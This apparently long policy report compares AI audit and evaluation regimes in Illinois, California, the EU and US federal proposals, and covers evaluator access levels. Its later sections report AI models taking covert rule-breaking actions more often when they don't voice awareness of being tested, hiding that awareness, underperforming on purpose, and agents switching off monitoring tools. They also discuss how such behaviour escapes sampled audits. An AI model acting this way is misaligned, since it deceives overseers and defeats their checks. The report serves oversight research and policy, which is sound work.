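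Volunteering for an audit can help a developer if someone sues over harm from its AI system, because an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. An earlier version of the bill offered much more protection by requiring the court to presume, if a certified model injured someone, that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

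The legislature also dropped a plan that might have produced a common standard. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version in which a new state commission would have written minimum standards based on California's legal requirements and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. Under the final law, the agency considers existing standards and convenes working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law doesn't require anyone to write a standard, though the groups may still agree on a good one.

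The other law, AB 1405, regulates how auditors behave. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The law's independence rules, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), are stricter than those in Illinois. They disqualify an auditor with any financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. A joint sales business like Accenture's would be much harder to defend under that wording. Auditors also can't examine systems they helped design, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited work at the company within the past year.

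The legislature weakened one rule before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to list any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, a requirement Illinois should have copied. But the report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. In Illinois the public gets a redacted report, but the Act requires it only to describe the information the auditor reviewed, and readers can't easily work out from that what the auditor never saw.

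New York State's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but does not require an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. If a company broke its framework, the state might find out only through an employee's report, an incident or its own investigation.

The RAISE Act is absent from this comparison because it has no audit to compare.

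| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must undergo an audit** | Employers using covered hiring or promotion tools | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Nobody |
| **Standard** | Impact ratios, with no failing score | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
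| **Auditor's access** | Data on past applicants, or test data if there is too little | All materials reasonably necessary | No specific right, but the report must list gaps |
| **Who receives the full report** | The employer | The developer | The audited company |
| **What becomes public** | A summary of the results | A summary and a redacted report | Information about the auditor, but not its findings |
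| **Penalty** | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The auditor can lose its registration |
| **Effect of an adverse finding** | None under this law | Possible fine if it reveals a violation | None under these laws |

### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

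The accord does not define the external auditor. One company might hire an accounting firm to confirm that its board committee met four times a year, while another might give METR access to its training runs. Both could claim they kept the promise. The Illinois Act is weak in several places, but it at least specifies what the auditor's report must contain and which conflicts of interest disqualify the auditor. The accord's main advantage is that companies can act on it now, more than a year before the first Illinois audits.

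The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationwide. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and four other members. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September.

According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill would require large frontier developers to publish a framework that meets minimum requirements, comply with it and undergo an annual independent audit. The minimum requirements could fix one of the main faults in the Illinois approach, which is that a company can pass by promising very little. How much they helped would depend on how demanding they were.

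Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, wants uniform national standards in place of separate state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The Illinois Act already allows the state's emergency management agency to designate a federal law that developers may follow instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. Congress could still override the Act directly.

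### The objection that the audits will be paperwork

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for gathering evidence and avoiding conflicts of interest, but none specifies how much testing is enough to show that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, or how often a safeguard may fail before it counts as inadequate.

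Without an agreed answer, two competent auditors could look at the same company and reach opposite conclusions. The company picks its auditor, so it will tend to hire whichever is easier to satisfy. Auditors might then compete by asking for less, until most of the work was confirming that the right documents exist and have the right signatures. Such a clean report could do harm, because readers would take it as evidence that the models were safe.

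Supporters of the Illinois law have a more modest aim for it. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. The Act adds a way to check whether developers follow their published plans, without deciding which models are good or bad. Akerman says California and New York do not yet clearly have such a check.

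This is a good answer to the charge that the audits are worthless. A company that publishes a strong framework and ignores it is more dangerous than one with an honest but weak framework, because the public trusts it more, and an Illinois audit could expose the first company without any new science. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about standards. Investors can compare two companies' profits because accounting rules require both to calculate them in roughly the same way. No comparable rules let a reader tell whether one developer's danger threshold is stricter than another's.

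Supporters also expect the standards to follow the demand. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards the infrastructure for later audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". A supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, argues that independent verification organisations can adapt in ways that fixed rules can't. This matters because AI tests can become too easy within months.

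Financial auditing offers some support for this view. American law began to require audits of listed companies in the 1930s, but the accounting profession adopted its first generally accepted auditing standards only in the late 1940s. Part of the push came from a scandal in 1938, when the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have reported millions of dollars' worth of inventory that didn't exist. Its auditors had never physically checked the inventory, and such checks became normal practice soon afterwards. AI auditors may learn from their failures in the same way, but those failures could do much more harm than losing investors' money.

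Illinois has a chance to act sooner. Starting in January 2029, its emergency management agency must report to the legislature every year, including any changes it recommends to the Act. The first audit reports should be available by then, and officials will be able to see whether different auditors have applied roughly the same standard.

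## Evaluators and auditors under European Union law

Under the Illinois Act, neither the auditor nor the state can hold back a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand that a developer withdraw one, but the outside evaluator that a developer brings in before a launch has no such power.

It is easy to confuse three European arrangements, because each lets an outsider examine a technology company:

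- The AI Act lets the Commission question developers, examine their models, and demand that they restrict or withdraw them.
- The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the companies that sign it to bring in outside evaluators for their most advanced models.
- The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year.

### What the Commission can demand

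The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It places extra duties on developers of models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. These developers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

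The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office handles enforcement. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

The European Commission's first formal step is usually a request for information. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online text of the Act, lets the Commission ask for the documents a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must give a purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer.

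If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* of the AI Act requires it to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before doing so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In that case, it doesn't have to show that the documents were inadequate. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

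*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Anthropic gave METR's embedded team similar access by agreement, but a developer that refuses the Commission can face a fine.

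The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could learn which problems the evaluators were looking for and prepare its answers. OpenAI, by contrast, discussed having its own employees watch outside evaluators at work.

These powers are better suited to evaluating a model than to auditing a company. Neither Article 92 nor the procedural regulation mentions interviewing employees. If the Commission wanted to know why a team had skipped a safety check, it would have to ask the developer in writing or in talks, and the developer would choose how to word the answer.

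*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

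In an emergency, the procedural regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without going through all of these steps. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the developer must appear at first sight to have broken the Act. None of the American laws gives an official that power over a frontier model. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch, so the power isn't a hold point, and it works only if the Commission notices the danger and acts in time.

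Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, mishandles a request for information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93.

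Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections are fair to developers, but they make fines a slow remedy when companies release new models every few months.

### How the Commission would choose its experts

The Commission can pick experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

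When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as the expert's contracts with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This flexibility is probably necessary, since METR, Apollo Research and others gained much of their experience of frontier models through agreements with developers. Under a strict ban, the Commission would have to rely on independent experts who had seldom seen an unreleased model.

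Experts must keep confidential information secret, and neither Article 92 nor the procedural regulation requires the Commission to publish what they find. A Commission evaluation could force a developer to fix a model without the public learning what was wrong.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

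Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety and security, including independent external evaluation of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) instead gives "more than thirty" as the number of companies that received either kind of request, so it is unclear how many had to answer questions about safety.

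Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to the break-ins by their models that summer. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

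On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request for information does not establish that a company broke the law. The press accounts up to mid-October mention no evaluation under Article 92 and no measure under Article 93.

The Commission may not have been ready to evaluate a frontier model. In September it was still building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had warned in July 2025 that the AI Office needed many more skilled staff. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had attracted leading specialists by paying much more than governments usually do.

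Bot Mutiny also reports that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers this summer's incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, while OpenAI said it never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong about models that stay inside a company, the Commission's strongest powers would not apply to the systems that caused the summer's most alarming incident.

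### The outside evaluations in the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The commitment to outside evaluation comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

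The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the evaluation terms. Meta is not on the list, so it still has to obey the Act but has made none of the Code's promises about outside evaluators. Many of the smaller signatories have no model advanced enough for the safety and security chapter to apply, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have one.

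**When a developer needs an outsider.** A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a systemic-risk model on the market, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It must repeat the assessment if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and usually every six months for its most capable models. It can reuse any earlier work that is still valid. Each full assessment must cover at least four risks:

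- helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- humans losing control of a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people.

The Code requires both outside evaluators and the developer's own staff to test the model for each risk. But during development it requires only lighter tests, which don't have to involve outsiders, so a model deployed internally may go without an outside evaluation until its release approaches.

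Under one of two exceptions, a developer doesn't need an outside evaluator for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that already counts as safe. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially add to the risk. It must also pose no materially different danger. This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It shouldn't exempt a developer's most capable new model, though the developer makes the comparison itself.

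The other exception lets a developer launch without an outside evaluation if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Without an outside evaluation, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify its use of either exception to the AI Office.

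An evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. It must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from the developer's control.

The developer still chooses the evaluator. It must explain the choice to the AI Office, but only in terms of the evaluator's qualifications, so it could drop a critical evaluator without saying why.

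Under the Code, evaluators should get "adequate" access to the model, including, where appropriate, its chain of thought, its internal activity and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Such a version would have helped ARC in 2023, when it had to edit GPT-4's refusals by hand. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, enough computing power and help from engineers. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse what they type into the model or what it answers.

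The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. This is far more useful than a few days before launch, but it is an example, not a fixed minimum. The meaning of "adequate" is also open to argument, and researchers have since proposed specific levels of access to clarify it.

Developers must give the AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, and any available reports from outside evaluators that the developer can share under existing confidentiality agreements. Developers have to publish only a summary of the report, with sensitive information removed, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

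The Code lets evaluators who test a model before release keep control over the publication of their findings, subject to any confidentiality terms they have signed. This is not a clear right to publish, because a developer can ask for a contract term that prevents publication.

The terms are better for evaluators who study a model after its release, though by then customers are already using it. Developers must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model falls under the "similarly safe or safer" exception. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing if they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the danger.

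A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. It sets the criteria for acceptable risk in its own framework and decides whether the model meets them. It must tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it could report that they found a problem and that it released the model anyway.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

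The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is the EU's longest-running attempt to make large technology companies hire independent auditors to assess how they handle risks to society, though it does not require audits of AI models as such.

Article 37 requires an audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include handling complaints about illegal content and assessing the risks created by its recommendation algorithms. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral and written questions. For an audit of a company's practices, this right is broader than the one in Illinois because it covers premises and oral questions.

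The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. It can't audit the same company under the Act for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the audit's result.

Each audit ends with one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion on any single duty makes the whole opinion negative. This stops a company from hiding one serious failure behind many minor successes. But a company that fails one duty can get the same opinion as a company that fails twenty, so readers have to look at the conclusions on each duty to tell them apart.

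Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes. The company then has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe what it will do instead. Neither METR's agreements with Anthropic nor the Illinois Act is known to contain a comparable duty to respond to each of an auditor's recommendations.

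The company must publish the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but it must explain the removals and send the complete reports to the Commission and the national regulator, which enforce the law.

### Standards that the audited company supplies

Most companies published their first audit reports in late November 2024, with large accounting firms doing much of the work. The reports exposed a weakness in the Act's standards, some of which are imprecise. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle notices of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner, but it does not specify a number of hours or an error rate. Many auditors relied on definitions and benchmarks supplied by the company they were auditing.

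Suppose a platform decides that "timely" means within ten days. The auditor samples its records, finds that staff answered 98% of notices within ten days, and reaches a positive conclusion. Even if that conclusion is accurate, the auditor has not assessed whether ten days is too long to leave a threat online. Another platform could set a limit of two days, miss it often, and receive a worse result despite answering notices faster.

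The problem is worse for the duty to assess risks to society. An auditor can confirm that a company held the meetings and wrote the documents that its procedure required. Judging whether the company was right to call a risk low is much harder, and an auditor that uses the company's own benchmark may never do so. The Illinois audits of developers' own frameworks could have the same problem.

A regulator with its own powers doesn't have to accept the company's definitions. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024, four months before the first audit reports came out. It fined X €120 million in December 2025. The Commission based the case on its own investigation, so the yearly audits at most supplement such investigations.

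### Who can stop a model

| | Commission powers under the AI Act | Evaluators under the Code of Practice | Auditors under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the outsider may see** | Documents on request, and the model up to employee-level access, including weights | "Adequate" access to the model and related information | All relevant data and premises, with answers to questions |
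| **Who decides what is published** | The Commission, with no duty to publish an evaluation | Before release, largely the contract; after release, the evaluator, usually with a delay of at most 30 business days | The company must publish the report but can redact it; regulators receive it in full |
| **What a finding does** | Can lead to required changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusal | The developer must consider the risk but makes the decision | The company must adopt the recommendations or explain why not |
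| **Who selects and pays** | The Commission selects its experts | The developer selects; the Code sets no rule on payment | The company selects and pays |

The Commission can withdraw a model, but it must first learn of the danger. Suppose an evaluator working under the Code finds, four weeks before a launch, that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The developer adds a filter, decides the remaining risk is acceptable and launches on schedule. The AI Office may receive the Model Report only on launch day. If the developer sends a shorter interim report first, the full one can arrive up to 15 business days later.

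Officials then have to spot the finding and decide whether they trust the filter. If they want to test it themselves, they must consult the AI Board, send the developer a formal request and wait for access, all while the model is available to the public. They could order interim measures sooner, but only if they already had grounds to think the developer had broken the Act.

The evaluator knew about the danger four weeks before launch, but the Code gives it no right to take the finding directly to the AI Office. A duty to send serious findings to the AI Office immediately would let officials start work before the launch without requiring anyone to publish a trade secret.

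## How much access supports which conclusion

ARC worked only with GPT-4's text inputs and outputs. METR's reviewers at Anthropic mostly read documents and questioned staff. Its embedded team can use the company's internal tools but has no right to see how Anthropic designs its models. OpenAI's assessors get selected checkpoints and training records and, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro, source code where an evaluation needs it. Illinois auditors will be able to demand documents, and the European Commission can demand a model's weights.

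As with ARC's tests, narrow access mainly weakens reassuring results. An evaluator who finds no problems has to rule out other reasons for not finding any, and each kind of access helps rule out different ones.

### From prompts to weights

The argument for deeper access largely goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe grey-box access, which reveals part of a model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers the material around the model, including training data, code and the developer's own test results.

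| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the replies | The prompts tried so far did not produce the behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model to stop refusing | The model probably lacks the ability, if the training was competent |
| White-box | Calculate attacks and examine internal activity | The model is less likely to be hiding the behaviour |
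| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code and test records | The developer did what it claims, in the areas the evaluator checked |

An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so black-box tests can find failures but can't rule them out. They also don't show whether the model would have answered a request that a filter blocked, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw they were meant to detect.

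With the weights, an evaluator can calculate how a small change to the input would change the model's output, and use that to search for an input that makes the model misbehave. Without them, the evaluator has to search by trial and error. The calculated prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. Researchers calculated prompts on openly available models that also worked on the closed ones. Attackers can therefore use a white-box method that an official evaluator with black-box access can't apply directly to the model under test. The advantage is smaller for language models than for image recognition, though, and skilled people writing ordinary prompts remain competitive.

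Fine-tuning helps an evaluator distinguish refusal from inability. Researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. If a competent evaluator trains a model to cooperate and it still fails to plan a cyberattack, that is much better evidence of inability than a refusal. The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights, because the evaluator can send training examples to the developer's servers. OpenAI has sold a service like this to ordinary customers.

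White-box access also allows interpretability work. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor limited to prompts can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can also check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, it can't be adjusting its answers to them. These methods are still unreliable, so for now they can only add to the evidence.

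For an audit of a company, the outside-the-box material probably matters more than the weights, because an auditor can't tell from the weights whether somebody skipped a safety check. The material also helps evaluators test the model. Fine-tuning a large model well can depend on settings that the developer spent weeks or months finding, and an evaluator who has to guess them may wrongly conclude that the model can't do something.

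### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when it is being tested as it does in use. METR doubted this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives measurements that support METR's doubt.

Apollo worked with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3, whose chain of thought sometimes included speculation that it was being tested. When the researchers removed this speculation, the rate at which o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who reported the 13.2% figure would have understated by almost half how often o3 acted covertly without those thoughts. The researchers learned this only because they could edit the model's reasoning, which black-box access doesn't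 allow.

Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. A newer technique, which translates internal activity into text, gave a figure of 16% for unspoken awareness. The gap between 6.5% and 16% is a reason for caution, because nobody has an independent way to check what a model has noticed.

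Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour then increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tool wherever a developer uses it. It also asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the model's internal activity. Its general rule is that outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

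Apollo would benefit from this rule, and it wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The request is still modest, because the developer has already built the tools and decided that its own tests required them. But Apollo goes further than its evidence when it says that evaluators must assume test awareness materially affects every black-box result. The o3 experiment measured whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. Test awareness is less likely to distort a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, because the model would have to fail on purpose. Models can do this, but deliberate failure is a different problem from behaving well during a test.

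### Access levels and assurance levels

The EU Code of Practice promises evaluators suitable access without specifying it precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels that they believe match the Code's own standards:

- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. It may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and they match it to what the Code calls "best practice".
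- **AL2** combines grey-box access with substantial information, and might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last. They match it to "the state of the art".
- **AL3** combines white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result. They match it to "more innovative" methods.

The proposal's levels are meant to describe access, and a developer could meet the lowest one and still leave its evaluator unable to support a reassuring conclusion. The proposal can therefore call black-box access best practice even though Casper, who also worked on it, had argued two years earlier that such access was insufficient for a rigorous audit.

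Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with the full weights and four days may learn less than one with black-box access and two months, because tests fail for routine technical reasons and evaluators need time to fix and rerun them.

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose measure how much confidence an audit of a company deserves.

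| Level | Duration | Typical access | Example of a conclusion it supports | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1**, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Hidden abilities, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2**, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, unredacted safety arguments, staff interviews | The developer's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
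| **AAL-3**, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, including tampered monitoring or hardware |
| **AAL-4**, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The developer kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

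Deep access to a model doesn't by itself give high assurance about the company. An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model for three weeks and still know almost nothing about the developer's other models, so its conclusion about the company would be at AAL-1 or below.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if investment began soon. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has much of what AAL-2 requires, including staff interviews and internal documents, but it lacks the authority to examine anything it likes, which AAL-3 requires.

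By one very uncertain estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers can easily afford any of these, so secrecy and a shortage of skilled auditors are bigger obstacles than price.

### How many records an auditor has to read

An auditor checking a company's practices will often rely on a sample of records. Suppose a developer's AI agents complete ten million tasks in a year, each with its own record. In one task out of every 10,000, or 1,000 tasks that year, the agent switches off a tool that monitors it.

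If the auditor picks one record at random, the chance of missing the behaviour is 9,999 in 10,000. With more records, the chance of missing it every time shrinks. For a behaviour that appears in a share *p* of the records, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random records is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 records has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one case. Reading 10,000 records raises the chance to 63%, and the auditor needs to read about 30,000 to reach 95%.

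An auditor who reads 30,000 random records and finds nothing can say that the behaviour probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Hundreds of cases a year could still occur. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices the behaviour whenever it appears. If an AI reads the records and catches only half the cases, the auditor needs about 60,000 records for the same confidence.

Much smaller samples work for other questions. In August, the investigators at OpenAI checked 100 random messages to estimate completeness, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. That was good enough for their purpose, but a sample of that size would have been nearly useless for finding something rare.

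The formula works only if every record has the same chance of being in the sample. Suppose the developer's software flags 900 of the 1,000 cases, and the company moves those records into a separate incident file controlled by its lawyers. It then gives the auditor 30,000 random records from the rest. The behaviour now appears in about 1 in 100,000 available records, and the auditor's chance of seeing it falls from 95% to 26%. The company can distort the sample this way without lying, and perhaps without realising it.

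If agents switch off the monitor only during internal work, and the company supplies only records from its public product, the auditor has no chance of finding an instance, no matter how many of those records they read.

Late delivery also weakens the result. An evaluator who can check 2,000 records a day needs 15 working days to read 30,000, which fits within a 20-day audit. If the records arrive with five days left, the evaluator can read only 10,000 and has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour. With one day left, the chance is 18%, and there is no time to ask about anything strange.

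The best protection is for the auditor to draw the sample from a complete index of records before the timed part of the audit begins. The auditor then needs some assurance that the index is complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's total use of computing power with the work it has disclosed, because a large set of missing tasks would leave computing power unaccounted for. This comparison is technically difficult, and they expect auditors at the lower levels to take the company's figures largely on trust.

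### What developers fear

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, collected the main ones in workshops that included frontier developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported their project. They acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical, and most of their real examples don't involve evaluators.

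Developers' gravest fear is that somebody will steal the weights. Something close to this happened after Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, when the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Even if an evaluator is honest, attackers could steal the evaluator's password or use an account that the developer forgot to close when the evaluation ended.

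Even small disclosures can expose trade secrets. A model's word probabilities can reveal details of its size and design, and documents about training methods could help a competitor build something similar. Developers also worry about evaluators working for several companies. Someone who learns at one developer that an unusual training method works can't forget it at the next, and may reveal it just by asking a well-informed question.

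Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from each other. This is a strong point, but a developer accepts that risk because it needs employees to build its models. Each evaluator adds to the risk, and the developer may see little benefit.

Expertise is also a problem, because few outsiders have fine-tuned a frontier model and a clumsy attempt could produce a false alarm or false reassurance. The developer's engineers may have to explain their systems while its security staff supervise the visit, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A developer might reasonably refuse to give its most sensitive material to people who don't know how to use it.

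Casper and colleagues suggest that a company may also refuse deeper access because it could expose weak safeguards or careless decisions, which could embarrass the company and help people who want to sue it. Such a company can cite security as its reason for refusing, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether that is the real reason.

Refusing deep access doesn't remove the risk of copying. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have sent OpenAI's models large numbers of automated queries and trained its own models on the answers. That would have required only the kind of access that OpenAI sells to customers. Hurel and colleagues conclude that developers should match their protections to each evaluation and avoid blanket restrictions.

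### Secure rooms, separated teams and cryptography

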